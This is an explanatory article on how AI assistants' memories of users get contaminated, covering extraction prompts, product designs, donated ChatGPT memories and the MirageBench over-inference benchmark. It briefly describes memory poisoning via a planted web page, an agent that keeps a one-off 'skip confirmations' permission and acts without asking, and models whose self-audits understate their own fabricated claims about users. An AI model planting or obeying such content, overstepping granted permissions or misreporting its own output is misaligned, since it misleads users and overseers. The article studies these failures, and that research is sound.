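# Provenance contamination in AI assistants' memories of their users

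## What assistants store about their users, and what provenance means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot keep notes about the people who use them. Each note, or memory entry, is a piece of text that the assistant stores in one conversation and can use in later ones, such as "User is vegetarian" or "User has a chemistry exam in June". These notes save people from having to repeat themselves, but they can be wrong because of provenance contamination. This means storing or using content as if it had an origin, force or scope that it did not have. For example, a user might ask for a single answer in French, and the assistant then treats French as their preferred language. Or a user might paste in a stranger's words, and the assistant later treats details of the stranger's life as the user's own.

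The notes are stored outside the model. All four assistants run on large language models, whose trained weights do not change while people chat with them, and nothing carries over from one conversation to the next by itself. Other software saves whatever the assistant appears to remember as text and puts it back into the model's input. This memory is a series of text-processing steps, many of them carried out by language models, and a detail lost at one step rarely reappears at the next.

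### The memory cycle

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests memory systems for specific failures, describes any such system as three operations. Summarisation turns a conversation history H into a shorter version H′. Storage takes H′ and the existing memory M and produces an updated memory M′. Retrieval takes a new query Q and picks from M a set of relevant memories R, which go into the model's prompt next to the query. The storage operation includes both deciding how new material fits with old and keeping the result. These two jobs fail differently, so they are worth separating, which gives a cycle of four steps: extraction (*MemFail*'s summarisation), consolidation, storage and retrieval.

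In extraction, a model reads a conversation and writes candidate entries from it. An hour of talk may yield two sentences, or none. The model paraphrases what it selects, which loses detail. In an example from Garg and colleagues, "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts". One of their tests checks for lost conditions, using an essay that mentions that a fictional negotiator draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. A system that stores only "draws elaborate maps" will answer yes when asked if he would draw one now, whether or not he has just finished a negotiation.

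Consolidation merges new entries with old ones, rewrites them, or deletes some. In Mem0, one of the systems that Garg and colleagues tested, a language model does this by issuing commands to add, update or delete an entry. The model may wrongly keep "Dan likes pizza" after Dan says he now hates pizza, or wrongly leave out "Dan likes burgers" because it treats liking burgers as contradicting liking pizza.

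Assistants' memory systems store information in different forms. Mem0 keeps short, separate facts. A-MEM keeps descriptive notes with links between them, and StructMem builds a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations that connect them. Any of these forms can include extra fields, such as a date or a pointer to the original conversation. A field helps only if the system fills it in correctly and later shows it to the answering model.

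Retrieval selects stored entries for a new request. The usual method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and fetches the k entries closest to the request. An entry can be close in topic without being relevant. Garg and colleagues store an essay about a woman, Yuki Tanaka, who avoids shellfish because of an allergic reaction, and then ask whether a different person eats shellfish. The right answer is that the system has no information, but the Tanaka entry closely matches the question.

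The answering model ends up with a few lines of text. It has no way to check them unless the system also fetches the original conversation.

### How four products do it

Assistants store some memory entries because the user asked for them and others without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often each happens in ChatGPT, using chat histories that 80 people had obtained under European data protection law and donated. In 65 of these accounts they found 2,050 memory entries, each written when ChatGPT called an internal tool during the conversation. They then searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a phrase. The search may have missed some requests, because the listed phrases are in English and 48 of the 80 participants came from Germany,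 Italy, France or Spain, but it is unlikely to have missed so many that users had in fact requested most of the entries.

The form of the memory matters as much as who started it. With a list of separate facts, one can ask where each entry came from. A rewritten summary combines facts into running text that the system revises as new conversations come in, so a single sentence may have several sources. Search over past chats retrieves passages from the conversations themselves, so the original wording is preserved at least until the model writes an answer from it.

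ChatGPT uses all of these. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, the newer "improved memory" continually updates a broad summary of relevant context, and users who have the option can switch back to the older list of saved memories. That list holds what the user asked ChatGPT to remember and what ChatGPT saved because it looked useful. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing guidance the user writes in the settings. It searches the history only when context seems likely to improve the answer. A Sources panel under a reply can show which chat, memory or email contributed, but OpenAI warns that the panel may not show every factor.

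Anthropic has moved Claude in the opposite direction, from a summary to separate items. Under the older design, which some Enterprise customers still had in August 2026, Claude wrote a summary of a user's chat history and refreshed it every 24 hours. The current design, described in Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, saves individual topics during the conversation. Claude does this both on its own and when the user tells it to "remember this". By default, it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats and cite them with links to the originals.

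Google separates what users explicitly tell Gemini to save from what Gemini infers about them. The saved entries are called "Instructions for Gemini", or "saved info" in some regions, and the examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include both commands ("Always give me vegetarian recipes") and facts ("Remember that I don't own a car"). The inferences come from the Memory setting, which uses past chats to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalised insights". Google says eligible users can also add connected apps, including Gmail, Google Photos and their YouTube history, so some of the information Gemini uses about a person never came up in a chat. According to Google's product page *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini determines for each request whether instructions, past chats or app data could help.

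Since November 2026 Gemini also has a memory summary, which sorts personal details under headings such as work, relationships and interests. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the United States, but that it also worked on a free account elsewhere. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) described telling Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats and finding the fact in the summary in English. Nothing important was lost, but the example shows that the summary contains the system's wording and not the user's.

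Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, uses saved memories, details inferred from chat history, and custom instructions. In May 2026, when the feature was still in preview, Microsoft explained that all of these are stored in a hidden folder of the user's Exchange mailbox. It later scheduled the general release of chat-history personalisation for mid-September to late October. Copilot may update or discard inferred details, but saved memories stay until the user deletes them, so Microsoft tells users that removing a fact completely can take two separate steps. Microsoft also says that when Microsoft Copilot comes across something that seems important, it asks whether the user would like to save it. This lets the user reject a bad entry before it is stored, provided they read the question.

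In ChatGPT, Claude's current design, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, a saved entry stays in memory after the conversation that produced it is deleted. OpenAI built its feature this way from the start. Its original announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, described memories that "aren't linked to specific conversations". Once the chat is gone, nobody can compare the entry with what the user wrote.

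Importing memories from another assistant adds a further step to the chain. Google's April 2026 post *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* invites people to ask their old assistant for a summary of their preferences and paste it into Gemini, which analyses the text and saves the details. If the old assistant's summary includes a guess about the user, Gemini receives that guess as text from the user.

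### Five attributes of an origin

Provenance is the record of an entry's origin, and it has five attributes. The speaker is whoever produced the words, which could be the user, someone the user quotes, the author of a web page, or the assistant itself. The role is what the speaker was using the words to do, such as state a fact, make a request, ask a question, quote someone or write fiction. Confidence is how firmly the speaker meant the words, and the date is when the speaker said them. Scope is the tasks and period the words were meant to apply to, such as one letter, one project or all future conversations.

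Contamination is the loss or falsification of any of these attributes, in the store or at the moment of use. Loss often has the same effect as falsification. A bare line such as "User prefers French" has no speaker, date or limits, so the natural reading is that the user stated this, meant it, still means it, and wants it everywhere. The loss does little harm when those defaults happen to fit, as with a birthplace, which needs no scope. But every default is wrong for a remark that someone made once, half seriously, about one piece of work.

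Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. In their 1993 review *Source Monitoring*, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay examined how people work out where a memory came from, such as whether they saw something or imagined it, or which of two friends told them a story. On their account, a memory does not normally come with a label naming its source, so people infer the source from the memory's sensory detail, the feelings that come with it, and how well it fits a place and time, as well as from general plausibility. People make mistakes when these clues mislead them, for example when they have imagined an event so vividly that it resembles one they lived through.

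An assistant that reads a bare entry is in a similar position, but it usually has fewer clues to the source because extraction has stripped away the original wording and context. However, engineers can attach a source label to a database entry, which nobody can do with a human memory.

### Dana's evening

A few-shot example is a sample input and output that someone places in a prompt to show a model what is wanted. Its form makes its role easy to mistake. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed how much a model can pick up from such examples in the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. One of their illustrations asks for translations from English to French and gives "sea otter" and "loutre de mer" as a sample pair. A person who types that pair is showing the model what a good answer looks like and has expressed no interest in otters.

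An invented user, Dana, has a single conversation with an assistant on 3 November 2026. She is writing a letter to a hotel and asks the assistant to reply in French while they work on it. She then asks for a short review of a bicycle trailer and pastes three sample reviews as few-shot examples, one of which begins "As a father of two". She mentions in passing that she might move to Lyon. Late at night she asks how long caffeine stays in the body and whether a nap can make up for a short night. Finally, she has the assistant read a web page about luggage that is full of praise for a brand called Velmora.

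| What happened | Bad entry | Attributes lost or falsified | What a correct store would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana asked for French for one letter | "User prefers replies in French" | Role (a request), scope (one letter) | Nothing, once she has finished the letter |
| She pasted a sample review | "User is a father of two" | Speaker (the reviewer), role (an example) | Nothing about her family |
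| She said she might move | "User is moving to Lyon" | Confidence, date | "On 3 November 2026 Dana said she might move to Lyon" |
| She asked two questions about sleep | "User has insomnia" | Speaker (the assistant's guess), role (questions), confidence | Nothing about her health |
| The assistant read a web page | "User likes Velmora luggage" | Speaker (the page's author), role (advertising) | Nothing about her taste in luggage |

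So a correct store holds one entry from the evening. A more inclusive store could also keep "On 3 November 2026 Dana asked two questions about sleep", which is true and correctly sourced but not very useful. Requests can be fair evidence for some purposes. In one illustration in Google's April post, a user has asked Gemini for summaries of popular non-fiction, and Gemini later recommends books with similar themes. This keeps provenance intact as long as the system treats the earlier request as a request and doesn't record that the user loves popular non-fiction.

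The errors can arise at different steps. "User is a father of two" is an extraction error, because the model that read the conversation mistook an example for a statement. The Lyon entry could be extracted correctly, with its "might" and its date, and lose both in a later round of consolidation. The Velmora entry could arise without malice, but an outsider could also write a page to plant it in the assistant's memory of Dana, which is called memory poisoning.

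### Where the definition stops

A model hallucinates, in the ordinary sense, when it produces content that is false or has no basis. If the assistant tells Dana that Lyon is the capital of France, it has hallucinated, but it has not mistaken the source of a fact about Dana. Each of the five bad entries, by contrast, starts from something real in the conversation. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the ChatGPT memories in their data to be directly grounded in the user's context. That is evidence against wholesale invention, but weaker evidence against contamination, because a review that Dana pastes is also part of her context. The two problems overlap when the assistant invents a fact about the user. If it stores "Dana has a sister" with no basis, it has hallucinated the content and also misattributed it, since the entry presents the model's invention as something it learned from her.

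An entry can also be true at first and go stale later. Suppose Dana does move to Lyon, the assistant records this with its date, and two years later she leaves for Ghent without mentioning it. The entry is now wrong about where she lives, but it is still a correct record of what she said and when. The assistant needs newer information to correct it. If the assistant had left out the date, the entry would have a second fault, and the missing date would hide the staleness.

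Privacy failures are also a separate matter. If an assistant correctly remembers that Dana might move and mentions it in an email to her employer, its record is accurate but it has told the wrong person. Scope, as defined above, covers the tasks and the period for which something holds, not who may learn of it.

The definition is harder to apply in two cases. In the first, Dana really does have insomnia, so "User has insomnia" is true. The entry still counts as contaminated, because the assistant inferred a medical condition from two questions and stored it as an established fact. For a single lucky guess, this may not matter to someone who cares only about the accuracy of the next answer. But the assistant would have written the same line about someone who had merely drunk coffee too late, and nobody reading the store could tell the two users apart. "The assistant's guess, from two questions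 on 3 November 2026" would be a clean label for the same content, whether or not the guess was right, and would at least give a later model a reason to ask before relying on it.

In the second case the assistant copies "As a father of two" word for word and files the quotation under Dana's name. A program that compared the entry with the conversation would find a perfect match, because Dana did send those words. But the reviewer wrote them, so the speaker attribute is false even though the copy is exact. Not every memory test counts this as a failure to store. When Garg and colleagues check whether a system has stored a fact, they instruct the grading model to accept any trace of it, even one attached to the wrong person, and they attribute any loss of critical detail to later summarisation. That rule is sensible for finding out which step of a system dropped a piece of information, but not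 for checking provenance, where attaching the fact to the wrong person is the error.

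## Instructions, examples and fiction stored as facts about the user

An assistant that saves memories without being asked has to decide which parts of a conversation are about the user. The model that extracts the memories reads a transcript in which each message is labelled "system" (the developer's instructions), "user" (what the person sent) or "assistant" (the replies). These labels identify who sent a message, but not who wrote the words in it or what the person wanted done with them. A single user message can contain a request, a friend's CV and a page of a novel.

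Contamination can happen by accident in three ways. The assistant can store a request meant for one task as a standing preference. It can store details from material the user gave it to work on as facts about the user. Or the model that extracts memories can copy an example from its own prompt and store that as a fact about the user. Researchers have published real memory entries that overgeneralize a request, and at least one that seems to come from fiction, but the evidence that extractors store their own examples is very limited.

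### Inside an extraction prompt

Mem0 is an open-source system that developers can use to give their assistants a memory (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025). One of its extraction prompts is public, and *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks* (2026) reproduces it with small changes.

The prompt begins with an instruction to pick out facts, memories and preferences. It then lists seven types of information to look for, including tastes in food, important dates, travel plans, health and work. In the few-shot examples that follow, "Hi." and "There are branches in trees." each produce an empty list, while "Hi, my name is John. I am a software engineer" produces a list of two facts, "Name is John" and "Is a software engineer". The prompt then gives some rules and the format of the conversation that the model has to read.

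From Mem0's examples, the model can learn that small talk yields nothing and that an introduction yields a name and a job. It can also learn to leave out context, since the output has no field for who said something, when or why. One sample user had a meeting "yesterday", and the sample output drops that word. Another is looking for a restaurant in San Francisco, and the output stores this passing request as an undated fact, "Looking for a restaurant in San Francisco", though it was probably true for one evening.

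The extraction prompt in *HERO* (2026), a paper on another memory system, goes further. It has the model convert all first-person statements into third-person "objective facts" and bans openings such as "User said that..." as redundant. In a system that saves plain sentences, these openings are the only place to record that a claim came from someone, though they do take up space in a store with thousands of entries.

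Mem0 has since rewritten its extractor. According to *Smart Extraction*, a guide from MemoryPlugin, which makes another memory product, the new version writes fuller entries of roughly 15 to 80 words and replaces phrases like "last week" with actual dates. Both changes keep more of an entry's origin. However, Mem0 also instructs the model to extract when in doubt. The model should typically find five to fifteen memories in a conversation of ten or more messages, and should reread the conversation if it finds fewer than three. The argument is that redundant entries do little harm because a later step can remove duplicates, whereas nobody can recover a fact the system never saved.

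That argument leaves out false entries. Removing duplicates does not remove a false entry, which may have no duplicate. The target could also add false entries in the conversations where contamination is most likely. Someone who spends forty messages polishing a colleague's report may reveal almost nothing about themselves, so a model that needs a third memory to meet the target has little to draw on except the report.

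### Requests that outlive their task

When Dana tells an assistant to "reply in French" while she is writing to a hotel, she uses the same words she would use to ask for French permanently. A person would know from the letter which she meant. An extractor can also tell, but only if it reads more than the sentence it is turning into a memory entry.

Dash and colleagues found examples in the donated ChatGPT histories of requests saved as facts about the user. After one person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." After another asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, it saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. Both inferences are reasonable, and the one about Nirvana is probably right. But the person could have been making a playlist for a friend, and the saved entry doesn't show that ChatGPT inferred the preference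 only from a request.

Applying a user's permission too broadly can do more harm than doing the same with a preference. *LifeFuse-Mem* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent with a standing rule to ask before it takes any action outside its own system. During one debugging session, the user tells it to skip the confirmations because everything is happening in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. If the memory system saves this as a lasting update, the agent may later take real actions without asking. *LifeFuse-Mem* calls this failure "temporary overwrite" and attributes it to storing temporary and permanent information in the same compact state. A list of plain-text entries has the same weakness if nothing in an entry marks when it expires.

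Developers disagree about how much evidence a standing preference needs. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents work with users over time, has extraction rules that treat explicit "statements, requests and confirmations" as strong candidates for long-term memory, even if they occur only once. The sample phrases are self-descriptions, such as "I usually...", so the rules may be meant more narrowly than they are worded. A model that took the wording literally would still have good reason to keep "reply in French". By contrast, LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building agents, instructs the model in its *MEMORY_SYSTEM_PROMPT* not to save questions that reveal no lasting preference, such as "Can you explain X?"

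The source code of Mozilla's Firefox browser includes a prompt for writing memories from a person's browsing, searches and chats. The prompt requires at least three similar records for each memory. It also tells the model to use cautious verbs, writing that someone "looked for" a product rather than "bought" it unless the records explicitly show a purchase.

An automatic search for better prompts produced a similar rule. In *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks*, a language model repeatedly rewrote an extraction prompt after analysing which memories had helped with later questions. The search started from a bare prompt and ended with one that rejects any preference not supported by at least two separate dates or events. With the final prompt, accuracy on PrefEval, which tests whether a model follows users' preferences, rose from 65% to 87.5%. Accuracy on MemBench-High,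 another personalisation test, fell from 87.5% to 87%. The prompt had also changed in many other ways, so the repetition rule may not have caused the gain on PrefEval.

A strict rule that stores only repeated statements would discard facts that users mention once and expect the assistant to remember, such as being vegetarian. Repetition also does not prove that a request is general. If Dana returned to her hotel letter on three evenings and asked for French each time, all three requests would apply only to that letter. Counting requests helps filter out passing whims, but for long projects the extractor still has to record what each request was for.

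Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving such conversations out. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how memory affects the variety of an assistant's answers, and needed reliable preferences from real conversations. It excluded conversations dominated by rewriting, translation, polishing, proofreading or summarising, because these usually express temporary requirements. The model that extracted the preferences had to quote the user's words as evidence for each one. Tan and colleagues still expected some preferences to go beyond what the user had said, so a second model, from a different family, checked the facts and scope of each. Two further models then discarded isolated requests and language defaults that the extractor had guessed from the conversation.

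This is indirect evidence that the problem is common enough to plan for, but Tan and colleagues do not report how many preferences failed for these reasons. Standard tests are unlikely to supply that number. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that current preference benchmarks reward models for following stored preferences but not for correctly declining to apply lapsed ones.

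### Other people's words and invented people

Material that a user pastes in, such as Dana's sample reviews, is labeled "user" no matter who wrote it. Mem0's newer software includes a prompt that threatens the model with a penalty for taking facts from assistant or system messages. This stops the system from recording that the user loves a restaurant that the assistant only recommended, but it doesn't protect against a stranger's words inside the user's own message.

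Mem0's rule for pasted documents may even increase the risk. As MemoryPlugin describes it, the extractor should save what a document contains rather than the fact that the user shared it. In the example, a legal case, the useful entry gives the case name and the year construction began, while "User shared a case summary" is close to worthless. This is clearly the right choice for a lawyer who returns to the case a month later, but it is dangerous for a CV. "Managed a hotel from 2014 to 2019" is a useful entry only if the CV is the user's own, and it would be false if the user had pasted a friend's. The extractor could keep both the content and its source by writing "A CV that the user pasted for review lists five years as a hotel manager".

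MemoryPlugin builds its own user profile from past chats. The profile is meant to exclude information about other people and anything the user is only helping someone else with. MemoryPlugin's example is a friend's CV pasted into a chat. A topic must also appear in at least three conversations before it enters the profile. MemoryPlugin gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often the model correctly identifies whose CV it is.

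A case in the ChatGPT data shows why that is difficult. Someone uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter about "my experience" and "my voluntary experience", and ChatGPT saved a name, presumably from the file, as the user's. The name is probably correct, since the person wrote "my". But people also write "my" when they draft an application for a partner or parent, and nothing in the entry shows that the name came from an uploaded document.

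A memory entry drawn from fiction may describe a person who does not exist. In another case from Dash and colleagues, a user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to "something more interesting", ruling out travel writer, photographer and anything to do with virtual reality. ChatGPT saved that this person's occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand". The researchers removed the name, so outsiders cannot be certain who this was, but the request only makes sense for an invented character. The entry is stored among facts about the user's life with no sign that it belongs to a story, and a model that reads it months later could easily mistake the character for a friend or a client.

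Fiction is harder to separate from facts about the user in role-play, because the user may speak as the character. Tan and colleagues excluded role-play from their data because, they said, people can "easily" confuse persona descriptions with the user's own preferences. Their filter removed conversations with phrases such as "pretend to be" or "act as a", and those that opened with a long message in which at least three lines began with fields such as "name:", "age:" or "personality:". Such a character sheet has the same form as a user profile, so an extractor that collects names, ages and traits would collect the character's.

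Figures of speech cause smaller errors of the same sort. *DyadMem*'s rules forbid the model from storing "my boss is a vampire" as a fact about the boss. At most, the model may record that the user is frustrated, and it should treat this as a passing episode. ChatGPT handled one such remark well in the donated data, storing it as "User describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas". The word "describes" shows that the comparison was the user's. An extractor following HERO's rule against "User said that..." might well have dropped that word.

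### John, Jordan and the examples in the prompt

The third source of contamination is the sample facts in the extraction prompt. A language model's output depends on everything in its input, which includes both these samples and the conversation. Only wording and formatting separate the two. If the conversation is short or empty, a sample such as "Name is John" may be the most fact-like text in the input. Once the system has saved it, the entry looks the same as one from a user called John.

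Developers try to prevent this in their prompts. Mem0's prompt includes the rule "Do not return anything from the custom few shot example prompts provided above." Mozilla labels its sample memories, such as a taste for Mediterranean seafood recipes, "for reference only; do NOT copy". Mem0 also tells the model not to take facts from system messages, which should keep developers' instructions out of the store. It is unclear from the prompts whether developers added these rules after real failures or simply as precautions.

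There seems to be no public record of Mem0's John, or any other extractor's sample user, turning up in an assistant's memory of a real person. The closest case comes from a forum for Pickaxe, a service for building chatbots. In *There is some issue with the memory or rag files*, an operator, chrisbehnke, complained that a life-coaching bot was calling a new user Jordan and claiming to remember the user's struggles with impostor syndrome. The operator could find no Jordan in the bot's files, memories or instructions.

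Another participant found the likely source in the bot's edit history. The operator's configuration included a sample dialogue in which a client says, "My name's Jordan" and later confesses to feeling like an impostor. Pickaxe places such dialogues after the system prompt as if they were ordinary messages between the user and the assistant, so the bot had nothing to distinguish Jordan's words from a real user's.

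This explanation is convincing because two details match, the name and the feeling of being an impostor. But the evidence is a single undated thread, and it shows only that the model answering the user treated an example as the user's history, not that any system stored the result. A memory extractor that later read the chat could store it. Mem0's older prompt allows facts from assistant messages as well as user messages, so a greeting to "Jordan" could become an entry about the user's name.

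Operators find other junk in memory stores. MemoryPlugin's *How Memory Systems Break in Production* describes a list of memories that included "A cat is better than a bat", a bare ellipsis and four nearly identical greetings. These look like small talk the system should have skipped, not copied examples. Mem0's *Custom Instructions* documentation warns developers that broad prompts let unrelated facts into storage and advises them to test with real transcripts.

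The evidence may be missing partly because the sample users have common names. The sample customer in Mem0's *Introduction to Custom Fact Extraction Prompt* is John Doe, and LangChain's sample user has the email address john@example.com. An operator who finds "Name is John" in a store cannot tell whether it leaked from an example or came from one of the many real users called John. If the sample user had a rare name, such as Quillon, a text search would be enough to identify a leak.

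Copied examples are easier to catch than pasted material. Mozilla's prompt requires the model to support every memory with a word-for-word quotation from the user's records. Software could reject any memory whose quotation does not appear in those records, which would stop a copied example. It would not stop a memory that Dana is a father of two, because the pasted review that mentions him is in Dana's records.

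### How faithful are ChatGPT's memories?

The study by Dash and colleagues is the best available evidence on what a widely used assistant stores. Its 2,050 memory entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, so ChatGPT saved something after about 9% of messages, nearly always without a detected request to do so. All participants had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT, and most lived in the United States or western Europe. The study covers ChatGPT's list of saved memories but not the running summary that OpenAI has since introduced.

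The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries. It found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of entries and especially protected data, most often about health, in 7%. By this count, 54% of participants had at least one entry containing especially protected data. On a sample of 100 entries, the model agreed with the researchers' own labels 74% of the time on average. The labels describe only an entry's text, not its origin, so a name counts as personal data whether it belongs to the user, a friend or a character in a story.

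GPT-4o labeled 52% of entries as containing psychological content, such as wishes, plans, feelings or beliefs. Desires appeared in 73% of those entries, compared with 16% for intentions and 14% for emotions. Desires could be this common because ChatGPT often turns requests into wishes, since anyone who asks for something wants it in some sense, or because people often talk about their goals. The labels cannot distinguish between these explanations.

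Dash and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the entries faithfully represent most of the conversations. They compared each entry with four increasingly large bodies of text. They measured the share of the entry's words that also appear in each text, and had GPT-4o rate how well the text supports the entry, from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated).

| Text compared with the entry | Average word overlap | Average rating by GPT-4o |
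|---|---|---|
| The user's current message | 47% | 3.4 |
| Current and earlier user messages in the conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus memories already saved in that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| The full history, including memories from past conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

Given the full history, GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. If those shares hold across all 2,050 entries, about 185 had weak or no support, an average of nearly three for each of the 65 accounts with memories. Two of the researchers checked 50 entries, ten for each rating, and agreed with the model 93.7% of the time.

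Some of the ratings are unfairly low because GPT-4o did not see the whole conversation. It did not see files that users had uploaded, so when it judged the cover-letter case on the current message alone, it rated the user's name as unsupported. The comparisons with user messages also leave out the assistant's replies. The character's new career in sustainable fashion may have been ChatGPT's suggestion, which the user accepted, but GPT-4o saw only a request for something more interesting and rated the entry as weakly supported.

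Other ratings are probably too generous. The scale measures whether the conversation supports an entry, and it has no rating for someone else's statement that appears in the conversation. A judge model might detect that a detail comes from a pasted review, but the study did not have it check for this separately. The two kinds of error shift the figure in opposite directions and nobody has measured either, so the true share of entries with sound provenance could be above or below 77%.

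The 84% figure is even weaker evidence. By the paper's definition, it is an average share of matching words, although the summary presents it as the share of memories grounded in what users said. It also depends on text that ChatGPT wrote. The overlap with the user's own messages in the conversation is 63%, and it rises to 84% only after the researchers add existing memories and past history. Some of that increase may be trivial, since many entries begin with "User", a word that is common in earlier entries but that people rarely use about themselves. The rest could include repeated errors, because if ChatGPT saved the same false fact twice, the first entry would count as support for the second.

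Dash and colleagues suggest that old memories may influence new ones, and memory software can allow this to happen. In a review of Mem0's code, Commonplace, another memory project, describes an optional component that inserts relevant memories into the user's latest message before the model answers. An extractor that read the altered message would find the system's own entries labeled "user". The prompts in *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks* came from training on conversations without memories, and the paper leaves conversations that contain them to future work.

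Word overlap can also rise when a correct entry is made false. One user told ChatGPT, "I already reverted the senate's ability to dissolve the house in this model". ChatGPT saved "User has reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model." Ignoring capital letters, 10 of the entry's 13 words appear in the message, an overlap of 77%. Leaving out "in their model" would have raised the overlap to 80%, but the entry would have wrongly implied that the user had changed a real constitution.

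## Traits the model infers and then stores

Nobody in Dana's conversation wrote that she has insomnia. The assistant concluded it from her questions about caffeine and naps, which makes it an inferred trait: an attribute of the user that the model concluded and the user did not state. Inferred traits range from a taste in music to a medical condition or a state of mind. (In the ChatGPT data from Dash and colleagues, 52% of entries had psychological content, though users had stated some of it outright.)

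An assistant must make inferences to be of much use, but it is hard to tell which ones the evidence supports and to decide which to keep.

### Four classes of claim

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduced MirageBench, a benchmark that measures how often models infer more about users than the evidence supports. It sorts every claim a model makes about a user into one of four classes. A grounded claim restates what the user said. A reasonable claim adds a single step of common sense, such as that someone still watching anime at 4am might be a night owl. A stereotype claim relies on assumptions about people with the user's job or background, as when a model tells a software engineer that their apartment has a modern and functional design. A fabricated claim has no basis in the evidence. For example, one model was told that a user climbed and had a cat, and wrote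 that the user wanted to meet someone with the same passion for adventure.

Stereotype and fabricated claims together make up over-inference, which means claims about a user that go beyond what the available evidence supports. A model's over-inference rate is their share of the total:

over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) / all claims about the user

Suppose an assistant describes Dana after her evening's conversation and makes five claims.

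| Claim | Basis | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "Dana might move to Lyon" | She said so | Grounded |
| "Dana can read some French" | She asked for replies in French | Reasonable |
| "Dana may be short of sleep" | She asked about caffeine and naps late at night | Reasonable |
| "Dana loves good wine" | A cliché about people who are drawn to France | Stereotype |
| "Dana has a sister in Lyon" | None | Fabricated |

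The rate is (1 + 1) / 5, or 40%. A sixth claim, "Dana has insomnia", is harder to classify. It takes more than one step of common sense, because plenty of people who ask about coffee and naps have no sleep disorder. But it isn't a stereotype, and it isn't strictly a fabrication, because her questions are some evidence for it. None of the four classes clearly fits a claim that has some evidence but not enough. A judge who called it fabricated would put the rate at 3/6, or 50%, and one who called it reasonable would put it at 2/6, or 33%.

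### What twelve models wrote

MirageBench has 150 invented users. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, but the model receives only three facts that the user has supposedly mentioned. One user, Alex Chen, works as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a coffee. All three facts are the user's own statements about themselves, so the benchmark tests only inference, not whether a model can tell the user's words from pasted text.

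Fifty of the users fit common stereotypes and fifty are neutral. The other fifty defy stereotypes. One of them, Derek Park, is a kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts heavy weights.

Twelve models, from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to the small Qwen3-8B, carried out six tasks for every user. Their instructions were to be "specific and personalized". Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then extracted and classified 143,616 claims from the responses.

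All twelve models over-inferred, at rates from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, with an average of 41.6%. Fabrications were about three times as common as stereotypes. The task made more difference than the model:

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
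| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

The models could base a gift idea on a stated hobby, but a letter of recommendation has to praise specific achievements, and a remark about a cat doesn't mention any.

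These figures depend on a single judge model, but it seems to have been fairly reliable. A human annotator who could not see the judge's labels checked 400 claims for over-inference and agreed with the judge on 95% of them. The human was a little stricter, rejecting 14 claims that the judge had accepted and accepting 6 that it had rejected.

The models over-inferred less about users who defied stereotypes (37.0%) than about users who fitted them (44.8%), and the gap appeared in all twelve models. The rate for neutral users (43.9%) was close to the rate for stereotypical users, so the low rate for unusual users is the one that needs explaining. Perhaps facts that break the usual pattern, such as a teacher being able to deadlift 500 pounds, make the models less likely to apply stereotypes. The classes measure whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so the lower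 rate doesn't mean that models describe unusual people more accurately.

### Can a model check its own claims?

After each task, the model also listed the claims in its own response and sorted them into the same four classes. In MirageBench, a developer who used these self-audits to choose the model with the least over-inference would have chosen Qwen3-8B, which reported 13.0% but had the highest rate according to the judge. Kimi K2.5 reported the most, 58.2%, but the judge put its rate at 43.1%, close to the average.

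Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the self-reported rate and the judge's rate was −0.60, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to +1 (identical rankings). The 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship, and the sample is small and includes several models from the same developers. But the interval suggests that the strong positive relationship a developer would need is unlikely.

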